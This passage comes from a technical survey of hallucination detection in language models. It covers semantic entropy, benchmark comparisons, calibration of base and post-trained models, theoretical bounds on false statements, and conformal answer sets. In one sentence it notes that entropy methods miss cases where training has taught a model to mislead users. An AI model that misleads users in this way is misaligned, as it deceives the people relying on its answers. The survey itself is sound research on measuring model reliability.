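They also extended the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A model split the texts into 150 factual claims, and the researchers found 45 of them to be wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged over the six questions. Comparing whole regenerated biographies would not work well, because one version may describe a person's family where another describes their career.

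This score had a higher AUROC than an adapted version of P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) had slightly higher accuracy once the system had discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims. Scoring one claim requires generating 18 new answers. Most errors came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim.

### Results in later benchmarks

Some of the early success of error detectors came from how answers were checked for correctness. Kuhn and colleagues, like many others, counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. This check tends to reject long answers even when they are right, so any score that rises with length appears to detect errors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) evaluated six detectors on three question-answering datasets, first with this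 check and then with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

With the better check, the AUROC of EigenScore, which measures how spread out the hidden states of several answers are, fell from 0.817 to 0.656 for Mistral-7B. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.782 to 0.712, and for Llama-3.1-8B it rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760. This made semantic entropy the best of the six detectors for both models. However, Janiak and colleagues found that simple statistics such as the average length of the sampled answers could rival it. This flaw in the original check affects the results of Farquhar and colleagues less, because they used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

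Semantic entropy did much worse in a larger comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for every detector. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors on question answering, averaged over up to eight datasets. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the sampled answers contradict the main answer. Perplexity uses only the average token probability of the main answer, so it needs no further samples. The semantic entropy probe and SAPLMA are small models trained on hidden states. The probe predicts semantic entropy, and SAPLMA predicts whether an answer is right.

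| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On mathematical problems, semantic entropy was close to chance for both Llama models, at 0.51 and 0.52. The benchmark used five samples per question instead of ten, which may partly explain the weak results. This can't be the whole explanation, because SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and did better with all four models. The questions also differ from those in the earlier experiments. Some are multiple-choice, and others come with a passage that contains the answer.

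Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, also found that perplexity outperformed semantic entropy. Its average AUROC over their eight datasets was 0.66 for Llama-3-8B and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.64 and 0.58 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues found the opposite for both of their models. Which measure is better seems to depend on the datasets, prompts and sampling settings, so an engineer can't assume that generating ten extra answers will improve on perplexity, which needs only the first. All of these tests used small or older models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current ones.

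### Variants

Kernel language entropy replaces the hard division into classes with degrees of similarity. It builds a matrix of the similarities between every pair of answers, scales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to one, and calculates the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers (s = 1) give an entropy of 0 and unrelated ones (s = 0) give 0.69 nats, as with ordinary classes. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give 0.33, where semantic entropy would give either 0 or 0.69.

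In tests by Villani and colleagues, this variant had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight datasets for both Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The average rose from 0.64 to 0.68 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.58 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini. However, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that semantic entropy did better than the kernel version on two of three datasets with LLaMA3-8B.

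Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy from a single answer, so the system needs no extra samples once it is in use. To build a probe, engineers calculate semantic entropy for a set of training questions and train a small model to predict it from the hidden states of one answer. In *OpenHalDet*, the probe did better than semantic entropy itself with three of the four models and equally well with the fourth. This is surprising because the probe is trained to approximate semantic entropy. The hidden states may carry information about errors that five samples do not show.

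Other tests of the probes were less favourable. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors and found that four of six common test collections include the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a simple comparison of texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. On HaluBench, which does not have this flaw, semantic entropy probes were near chance, while SAPLMA and a similar classifier trained on labelled errors reached 0.91. On RAGTruth, where answers are supposed to follow a source text, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

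Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A classifier trained on labelled hidden states did better than semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, but it performed poorly in a new language if its training data were only in English.

### Errors that a model repeats

A model that learned a common misconception in training may give the same wrong answer every time. Its semantic entropy is then 0, the same as when it consistently gives a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not detect such errors, systematic failures of reasoning, or cases where training has taught a model to mislead users. They suggest that confabulations are still a large share of errors, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could in principle learn to recognize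 the other kinds too. This inference is weaker now that trained classifiers have outperformed semantic entropy on several benchmarks.

Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. Li, Dai and Li sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the wrong answers, all ten samples were identical. Other wrong answers had low but nonzero entropy. An entropy threshold that accepted 80% of the right answers also accepted 30% of the wrong ones on SQuAD and 34% on NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches.

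To make such errors visible, the researchers trained models on several paraphrases of each correct answer, so that their output would vary more. The share of wrong answers that passed at the same 80% level fell to 22% on SQuAD and 19% on NQ-Open. However, the training lowered the accuracy of LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%, although it hardly changed accuracy on the other two datasets.

In longer texts, one error can make the next ones harder to detect. If a model invents a university for the subject of a biography, it may then name a professor and a thesis topic that fit the invention. Each later claim follows plausibly from the text so far, so the model is less likely to vary it. Chakrabarti (2026) tested this in *Reliability Scales Inversely* with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Chakrabarti checked the claims in their answers against the web and compared the first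 false claim in a run with those that directly followed it.

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later false claims than on the first ones. For the largest of the four models, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. Later claims made up most of the errors (10,900, compared with 2,858 first ones). These entropy figures are averages over false claims only. How well the measure separates true claims from false ones also depends on the entropy of true claims in the same positions, so the result shows a weaker signal but doesn't show that the measure fails completely. It suggests that a detector tested on single questions will miss more errors in long answers.

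### Entropy and the chance of error

Semantic entropy describes the whole set of samples, so it doesn't depend on which answer the user receives. If ten answers split 6–3–1, the entropy is 0.90 nats whether the system returns the answer that came up six times or the one that came up once. This may be one reason SelfCheckGPT, which compares the samples with the main answer, did better in *OpenHalDet*.

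Entropy can also rank questions differently from the share of the most common answer. A 7–3 split has an entropy of 0.61 nats and an 8–1–1 split has 0.64. By entropy, the second question looks slightly riskier, although its most common answer has more support. High entropy may not indicate any risk if a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a European capital may answer "London" five times and "Paris" five times, which gives 0.69 nats with no errors. Li, Dai and Li blame this effect for some of their weaker results on NQ-Open.

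A high AUROC does not show how often answers at a given entropy are wrong. The threshold from NQ-Open accepted 80% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones. With those rates, if a model answers 90% of all questions correctly, about 4.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it answers only 30% correctly, about half of them are wrong. The AUROC could be the same in both cases, because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Accuracy can vary this much in practice. Across the combinations of model and dataset that Villani and colleagues tested, the share of wrong answers ranged from 4% to 78%.

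### Adding a calibrated threshold

To interpret an entropy value, an engineer needs questions with known answers from the same source as the questions the system will be used on. The simplest approach is to sort these questions into bins by entropy and measure accuracy in each bin. Suppose all ten samples agree on 400 of 1,000 such questions, and the model is right on 340 of those 400. The system can then report 85% confidence for unanimous answers. With five bins chosen in advance, the guarantee for binning limits the expected calibration error to 0.05. The 85% accounts for errors repeated across all ten samples only on average, so a user still can't tell which unanimous answers are wrong.

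Alternatively, a system can flag every answer whose entropy exceeds a threshold. The guarantee then depends on which examples set the threshold. If the engineer uses the conformal rule, setting the threshold to the value at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ among the entropies of n right answers, the system will flag a new right answer with probability at most α. This limits false alarms but does not limit how many wrong answers go unflagged.

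Villani and colleagues also start from a set of correct answers. Their method records how uncertain the model was about each token in them and flags a new answer whose token entropies are unusually high. It needs only one answer per question and ranked answers slightly better than semantic entropy on average. They prove that false alarms become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, assuming that token entropies are independent draws from one distribution.

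For short answers, though, this bound is nearly uninformative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a threshold half a nat above the average for right answers, the bound on the false alarm rate is 0.92 for a 20-token answer and falls below 0.1 only after about 540 tokens. If the system considers only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 42 tokens. The researchers also acknowledge that no test of this kind can detect an error if the model's token entropies look the same as they would for a right answer.

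Limiting how many wrong answers pass requires labelled errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives theoretical support for this. In its idealized setting, detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying an unknown language from sample sentences, but detection becomes possible when the detector is also given labelled errors.

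With 99 wrong answers and α = 0.1, an engineer would set the threshold at the 10th smallest of their entropies and accept only answers strictly below it. A new wrong answer from the same source then passes with probability at most 10/100. If 12 of the 99 have an entropy of 0, in line with the 12% of identical errors on SQuAD, the threshold is 0. No answer can be below that, so the system rejects every answer, including the right ones. At α = 0.2, the threshold is the 20th smallest entropy, and the system can accept unanimous answers as long as fewer than 20 of the 99 wrong ones are unanimous. More calibration data would not remove this limit, because it comes from how often the model repeats its errors.

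## When a model's own answer frequencies are calibrated

Turning an entropy value into a chance of error requires questions with known answers. For some language models, however, an answer's frequency among the samples already matches its chance of being correct, so an answer that appears in 70% of samples is correct about 70% of the time. This holds mainly for base models, which are trained only to predict text, and mainly when they answer without reasoning first.

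### From single tokens to meanings

Early evidence came from multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on questions with lettered options, and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

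A multiple-choice letter is a single token, and training teaches a base model to match the frequencies of tokens in text. In free text, the model divides its probability among many wordings, so Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibrated answers from a model that could not see the options. Calibrated token predictions also do not guarantee sensible sentences. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produce gibberish.

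Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration for meanings instead. Their collapsing function B turns the language model into a classifier whose labels are semantic classes. For a question x, let π_x(k) be the probability of class k, and let k* be the most probable class, so that the semantic confidence is π_x(k*). With y as the reference answer, the model is B-confidence-calibrated if

P(B(x, y) = k* | π_x(k*) = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

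Whether this holds can depend on B, since a model may be calibrated on the year of an event but not on the exact date. The definition also covers only the most common answer. If 20% of the samples agree on a second answer, the definition doesn't require that answer to be right 20% of the time.

### Calibration and the training loss

Base models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Nakkiran and colleagues connect this loss with calibration through a simple kind of adjustment to the model's probabilities. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every response in the most common class by a factor that may depend only on the semantic confidence, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. They prove (in their Theorem 7) that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated on a distribution of questions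 exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on them.

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If the factor is e^t, the average loss on these questions changes by

log(0.7 · e^t + 0.3) − 0.6 · t.

The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the 60% of questions whose correct answer is in the adjusted class. The slope of this curve at t = 0 is the confidence minus the accuracy, 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss. The best factor is about 0.64, which reduces the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 and the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. If the model had been right 70% of the time, the slope would have been zero, and no factor would have lowered the loss because the curve is convex.

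The theorem does not show that real base models are calibrated, because that conclusion needs two more steps, for which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial proofs.

The first assumption is that training leaves no easy-to-learn improvement. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this. The assumption is also plausible because developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training past that point, since they care about the number of errors rather than the loss. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, this difference explains why some image classifiers are badly overconfident while base language models are not.

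The second step is that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. A language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time. Suppose it answers a question with "Paris" 70% of the time and "Rome" 30% of the time, and should reduce "Paris" to 60%. It must then make "Paris" about 14% less likely as a first word and "Rome" a third more likely. An opening such as "It's", which leads to "Paris" 70% of the time, should stay as likely as before. The model therefore needs to estimate how often each opening leads to the model's most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had these estimates, but they don't prove that training would find it.

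The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, for instance, because that benchmark collects common misconceptions.

### Tests on base models

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for models trained with other objectives, or for models that reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought). Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets:

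- TriviaQA
- SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level mathematics problems

The researchers used up to 10,000 questions per dataset and put five solved examples in each prompt. The examples led the model to answer with a word or phrase, with a full sentence or, in mathematics, with a chain of thought. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error.

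Nearly all base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Semantic calibration did not improve with size, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions did. Small models were right less often, and their answers varied correspondingly more.

### Post-training

Developers usually train a base model further so that it follows instructions or earns a reward. Many of these models were miscalibrated in the same tests, and most of those were overconfident. Training for reward can cause overconfidence. Suppose that, given the information a model has, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model that gives each answer at those rates is calibrated and is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right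 60% of the time and earns more reward, but its semantic confidence is now 100%. Cross-entropy loss penalizes this severely, because the model assigns zero probability to an answer that is right 40% of the time.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that calibration depends more on the training objective than on whether a model has had further training. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses both used cross-entropy loss. The third version was also trained with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. It was clearly miscalibrated when it answered in sentences, and the other two were better calibrated. This is only one family of models, but the result matches the theory's prediction.

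*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a similar effect on multiple-choice questions. The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones, rising to 0.22 when the questions used the tuned models' normal chat format. All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated after tuning. The increase in calibration error ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to 0.36 for the smallest Gemma 3 model. These figures concern the probabilities of single answer letters, so they support the finding about post-training but do not test calibration on free text.

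Changing the temperature is sometimes enough to repair the damage. Kadavath and colleagues found that it made their preference-trained models fairly well calibrated on several multiple-choice tests. This works only if the probabilities still differ between easy and hard questions. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. They argue that recalibration cannot recover information that the scores no longer contain.

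### Chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought also broke calibration on mathematics problems, even in base models, which became underconfident. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so the subject was not the cause. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. For example, if 60% of the chains reach the correct answer and the rest make unrelated mistakes, the correct answer is the most common one on nearly every question. Semantic confidence is then 60%, while accuracy is close to 100%. Post-trained models that used chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

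The proposed explanation is that a model cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights on top of an existing model. They sampled answers to GSM8K problems from five Qwen2.5 base models and trained the additional weights to output the final answers directly, aiming to reproduce each model's own distribution of answers, right or wrong. For chain-of-thought, the model with these weights had to predict the result without the reasoning.

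They measured success on 2,000 held-out problems as the gap between the trained predictor's loss and the model's semantic entropy, the lowest loss any predictor could reach. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, those with a small gap were also well calibrated. The largest gaps and calibration errors came from chain-of-thought and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The test doesn't require correct answers, so an engineer could use it to predict whether a model will be calibrated on unlabelled questions. However, the evidence is a correlation in one model family on one dataset.

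Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They collected 685,000 long responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models to science and mathematics questions, with ten samples per prompt. Answer frequencies were well calibrated across model families and datasets, while the other three confidence measures they tried failed. They excluded base models from this experiment because those models did not handle the long-form task well enough.

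Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, so the samples could only split between "correct" and "incorrect". Wrong answers therefore could not scatter, which is what made base models underconfident on GSM8K. They also relied mainly on the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high for a miscalibrated model. If accuracy is 30%, 50% and 70% at confidence levels of 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is perfect even though the model is always overconfident by 20 points. They inspected calibration plots too and found good agreement, but with only 250 questions per dataset.

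Two other studies of reasoning models are more cautious. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that answer frequency tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but it does not treat frequency as a probability of being correct. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), agreement between samples was consistently a weaker signal than confidence stated in words, and combining the two with two samples worked better than using either alone with many samples. Engineers should therefore check answer frequencies on labelled questions before reporting them as probabilities, at least for post-trained models and models that reason before answering.

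### False statements about rare facts

A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates. Its semantic confidence in each date is about 0.3%, and it is right about 0.3% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala prove a related result about models that generate text without a prompt. It concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They call a model calibrated if, for every z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in the source of its training text.

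The result depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. With n training documents that each state one fact, the monofact rate is the number of such facts divided by n. It estimates how often a new document would contain a fact that the training data lack, because a training document chosen at random can stand in for a new one. Its fact is missing from the other documents exactly when it appears only once in the training data, and the chance of this is the monofact rate.

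If the monofact rate is 20%, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements outside its training data. A model that only repeated its training data would give those statements a total probability of 100%, although the source gives them about 80%, so it would be miscalibrated by about 20 points. Among the unseen statements, the model has no way to tell true ones from false ones. Far more of them are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

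hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n,

where F is the number of facts and H is the number of possible false statements of the same kind. Suppose a million documents have a monofact rate of 20%, and there are 100,000 false statements for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.003 and 0.007, so at least 19% of a calibrated model's statements are false.

The proof makes several assumptions:

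- Every document contains at most one fact of this kind, and the training data contain no errors.
- The documents are independent draws from a source that does not change.
- False statements far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker bound for cases where this holds only approximately.

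Some of these simplifications make the result more convincing, because errors in real training data would probably add to a model's mistakes. Others could make it less convincing. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, for example, that documents with several facts might make false statements less frequent. The bound does not apply to the many facts that follow patterns a model can learn. It also does not explain invented references to books and articles, since most real references appear more than once in the training data.

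The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that is nearly calibrated and produces false statements at no more than the monofact rate. It repeats known facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns produced more false statements when the training data contained more novel facts, as the theorem predicts.

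Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the same framework to show that any model that generates anything outside its training data, calibrated or not, will with high probability sometimes generate falsehoods. They also prove lower bounds that do not weaken as the training data grow, without assuming that unseen statements have the same expected probability. The framework counts a statement as true only if the source could have produced it, so a correct discovery that the source could never contain would count as false.

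### Whether abstention escapes the bound

The original theorem has no questions and no option to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add both. In their version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, and "I don't know" never counts as an error. The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an actual answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

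error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term δ measures miscalibration at a single cut-off. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it considers likely and the probability that the training source gives to those same responses.

This version is also more useful for birthdays, where each right answer has only 364 wrong ones. In the earlier bound, the term 300 · F/H would be 0.82, which would cancel most or all of the monofact rate. Here the corresponding term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a model with δ = 0 gives a false answer at least 18% of the time.

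A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, but only if δ is large. Suppose the training source always answers, and a model has learned the answers to 80% of the questions. If the model replies "I don't know" to the other 20%, it makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated by 20 points in the theorem's sense, because it gives all of its probability to responses that the source produces only 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

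This kind of miscalibration does not necessarily mislead users. The model in the example abstains at a different rate from its training text, but its semantic confidence and its accuracy are both 100% on the questions it answers. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid false statements and still report honest confidence. The drawback of abstaining is that some questions go unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can avoid every hallucination by abstaining on every input.

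## Sampling a set of answers that contains a correct one

A system that is unsure of an answer can abstain, or it can return several candidates and guarantee that at least one is correct. No system can score every possible text, so researchers have tried building such a set token by token, or by sampling whole answers until the set is likely to contain a correct one.

### Guarantees for single tokens

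A language model chooses each token from a limited vocabulary, so ordinary conformal prediction can produce a set of candidates for the next token. But errors accumulate over the course of an answer. If the set at each step contains the correct token 95% of the time, the probability that all the sets for a 20-token answer contain the correct token is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, apply this idea to beam search. Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers by one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best. Their version keeps every extension whose score reaches a threshold, so the number of candidates varies. To set the thresholds, the method starts with a calibration set of correct answers and drops the share α with the lowest scores at each step. The highest score it drops becomes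 the threshold for that step. After L steps, coverage is at least

(1 − α)^L.

An engineer can compensate with a smaller α, but this requires more calibration data. Coverage of 90% over 20 tokens needs an α of about 0.5% per token and at least 190 calibration examples. With fewer examples, the rule cannot drop any of them and must keep every possible extension. For 200 tokens, α is about 0.05% and the minimum is roughly 1,900 examples.

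The sets can also become very large. One of the two tests used a small model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction as a string of up to 50 tokens. Keeping the correct token 99% of the time guaranteed only 60% coverage, with four candidates on average. At 99.5%, the guarantee rose to 78% and the average set grew to 47 candidates. The other test involved adding two integers, with answers of at most five tokens. In that test, keeping the correct token 99% of the time guaranteed 95% coverage with about ten candidates.

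In both tasks, each input has a single correct output string, which is usually not true of free text. Deutschmann and colleagues therefore consider their method better suited to scientific tasks than to general language tasks.

### Conformal language modeling

Quach and colleagues sample whole answers instead, and calibrate the rules for which answers to keep and when to stop. Their method, conformal language modeling, works as follows:

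1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score is too low. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer, adjusted for length.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set, as measured by ROUGE-L.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set and calculate a score for the whole set. If this score is high enough, stop. If not, return to step 1, unless the system has reached its maximum number of samples.

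The score for the whole set can be the number of samples taken so far, the highest quality score in the set, or the sum of the quality scores. The example below uses the sum, with invented quality scores for answers to the question "When did the Titanic sink?" The system rejects answers with a quality below 0.2 or a similarity above 0.7, and stops sampling once the sum reaches 0.8.

| Sampled answer | Quality | Highest similarity to the set | Result | Sum |
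|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 April 1912" | 0.40 | – | Added | 0.40 |
| "In 1921" | 0.10 | – | Rejected for low quality | 0.40 |
| "On 14 April 1912" | 0.35 | 0.86 | Rejected as a duplicate | 0.40 |
| "15 April 1912" | 0.45 | 0.67 | Added, sampling stops | 0.85 |

The set contains two dates, and the second is correct. With a similarity limit of 0.6, the system would have rejected the correct date as a duplicate of the wrong one. It would have stopped before sampling the correct date if the stopping threshold had been 0.4. So whether the set contains a correct answer depends on all three thresholds together.

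Quach and colleagues use a simplified case to show why a stopping rule can guarantee coverage. Each sample has a 30% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that none of k samples is correct is then 0.7^k, which is 11.8% for six samples and 8.2% for seven, so seven samples are enough for 90% coverage.

In practice, the success rate differs between questions. If it is 55% for half of them and 5% for the other half, the average is still 30%, but seven samples per question include a correct answer for only 65% of the questions. Reaching 90% takes 32 samples per question, most of which are unnecessary for the easier half. This is why the method's stopping rule depends on the sampled answers.

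### Learn Then Test

Conformal risk control requires a single threshold along which the loss never rises, but the three thresholds here have no such order. For instance, a stricter quality threshold may remove a correct answer, but it may also prolong sampling enough for the model to produce one. Quach and colleagues instead use Learn Then Test, which treats choosing thresholds as a series of statistical tests.

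For every combination of thresholds, the method tests the hypothesis that the sets miss more than a share α of the time. If the sets miss on k of the n calibration questions, the p-value is

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k).

The p-value p is the chance of seeing k or fewer misses if the true miss rate were exactly α, and it would be smaller for a higher miss rate. If p is at most δ, the method rejects the hypothesis and accepts the combination. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, four misses give p = 0.024 and five give p = 0.058. At δ = 0.05, the method therefore accepts a combination only if it misses on at most four questions.

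Conformal risk control would allow nine misses among 99 questions, because its guarantee is only an average over calibration sets. Learn Then Test also limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set, with δ as the second tolerance:

P( P(the set contains a correct answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With the values above, at most one calibration set in 20 leads to thresholds with true coverage below 90%. This extra assurance requires a smaller safety margin as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 questions, a combination may miss on up to 84.

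Testing many combinations creates another problem, because some will have few misses by luck. Ten values for each of the three thresholds give 1,000 combinations. The simplest correction divides δ by 1,000, but with 100 questions, only a combination with no misses would then pass.

Quach and colleagues avoid this by splitting the calibration set. They use the first part to choose and order the most promising combinations. They test these on the second part, one after another at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. A bad combination can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has probability at most δ. Among the combinations that pass, they choose the one that best balances small sets and few unnecessary samples. If none passes, the method returns no thresholds.

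The binomial formula requires the questions to be independent draws from one source. Quach and colleagues point out that this excludes conversations, where each prompt depends on the previous ones.

### The experiments of 2023

They tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, with at most 20 samples per question and δ = 0.05. The models were small by current standards, the largest being LLaMA-13B, which answered the trivia questions. Over 100 trials, the average miss rate never exceeded α on any of the three tasks.

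The researchers compared their set sizes with those of a baseline that takes the same number of samples for every question. On TriviaQA, sets scored by their highest or summed quality were less than half as large as the baseline's, averaged over achievable error rates. On the two tasks with longer texts, the baseline's sets were about as small, but it took more unnecessary samples than the version that scored sets by their highest quality.

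*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports set sizes for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA. At a target of 75% coverage, conformal language modeling returned 2.3 answers on average, while taking a fixed number of top answers required 5.3. At 70%, the averages were 1.4 and 2.5. A stronger model would need fewer answers for the same coverage, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Quach and colleagues also used the same tests to calibrate a threshold for selecting individual sentences from the sampled texts. With a probability of at least 1 − α, every sentence selected by this threshold is correct. The model's own probability is a poor score for a sentence, because a correct sentence that follows a wrong one can have a low probability. Using a classifier that scores each sentence separately allowed the system to select more sentences.

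### When no sample is correct

Every prediction set consists of sampled answers, so no threshold can help if all the samples are wrong. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the probability that this happens the minimum achievable risk. With 20 samples, the lowest α that conformal language modeling can reach is the share of questions on which all 20 are wrong. Beam search has the same limit. In the chemistry test, the top five candidates from an ordinary beam search included the correct product 64% of the time, and the top ten included it 70% of the time.

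Li and colleagues took 20 samples per question from five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on six datasets that included medical and financial questions. Coverage was close to or above the target when α was above the estimated minimum, but typically fell short when α was below it. A stricter correctness check raised the minimum, while taking more samples lowered it, with diminishing returns.

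The earlier example with success rates of 55% and 5% shows why the benefit of additional samples shrinks. Going from one sample to seven lowers the chance of having no correct answer from 70% to 35%, but going from seven to 20 lowers it only to 18%, because after seven samples nearly all of the remaining failures are on hard questions. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, further samples do not help.

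The exact condition for an achievable α is slightly stricter than the paper's theorem implies. Li and colleagues estimate the minimum as the number of calibration questions on which every sample fails, divided by n + 1. With 99 questions and 30 such failures, this is 30/100 = 0.30, and their theorem covers any α of at least that value. But they choose the threshold by conformal risk control, which adds one further error for the unseen question. Even if the system returns all of its samples, the rule requires

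(30 + 1) / 100 = 0.31 ≤ α,

so at α = 0.30 no threshold satisfies it.

Setting α to 0.31 does not fully restore the guarantee either. The standard theorem assumes that the most cautious setting always meets the target, which here means that the largest set always contains a correct answer. This is false for any question without a correct sample. Suppose the true minimum error rate is 35% and a user asks for 31%. About one calibration set in five will have 30 failures or fewer by chance. The rule will then return a threshold, although no threshold can bring the error rate below 35%.

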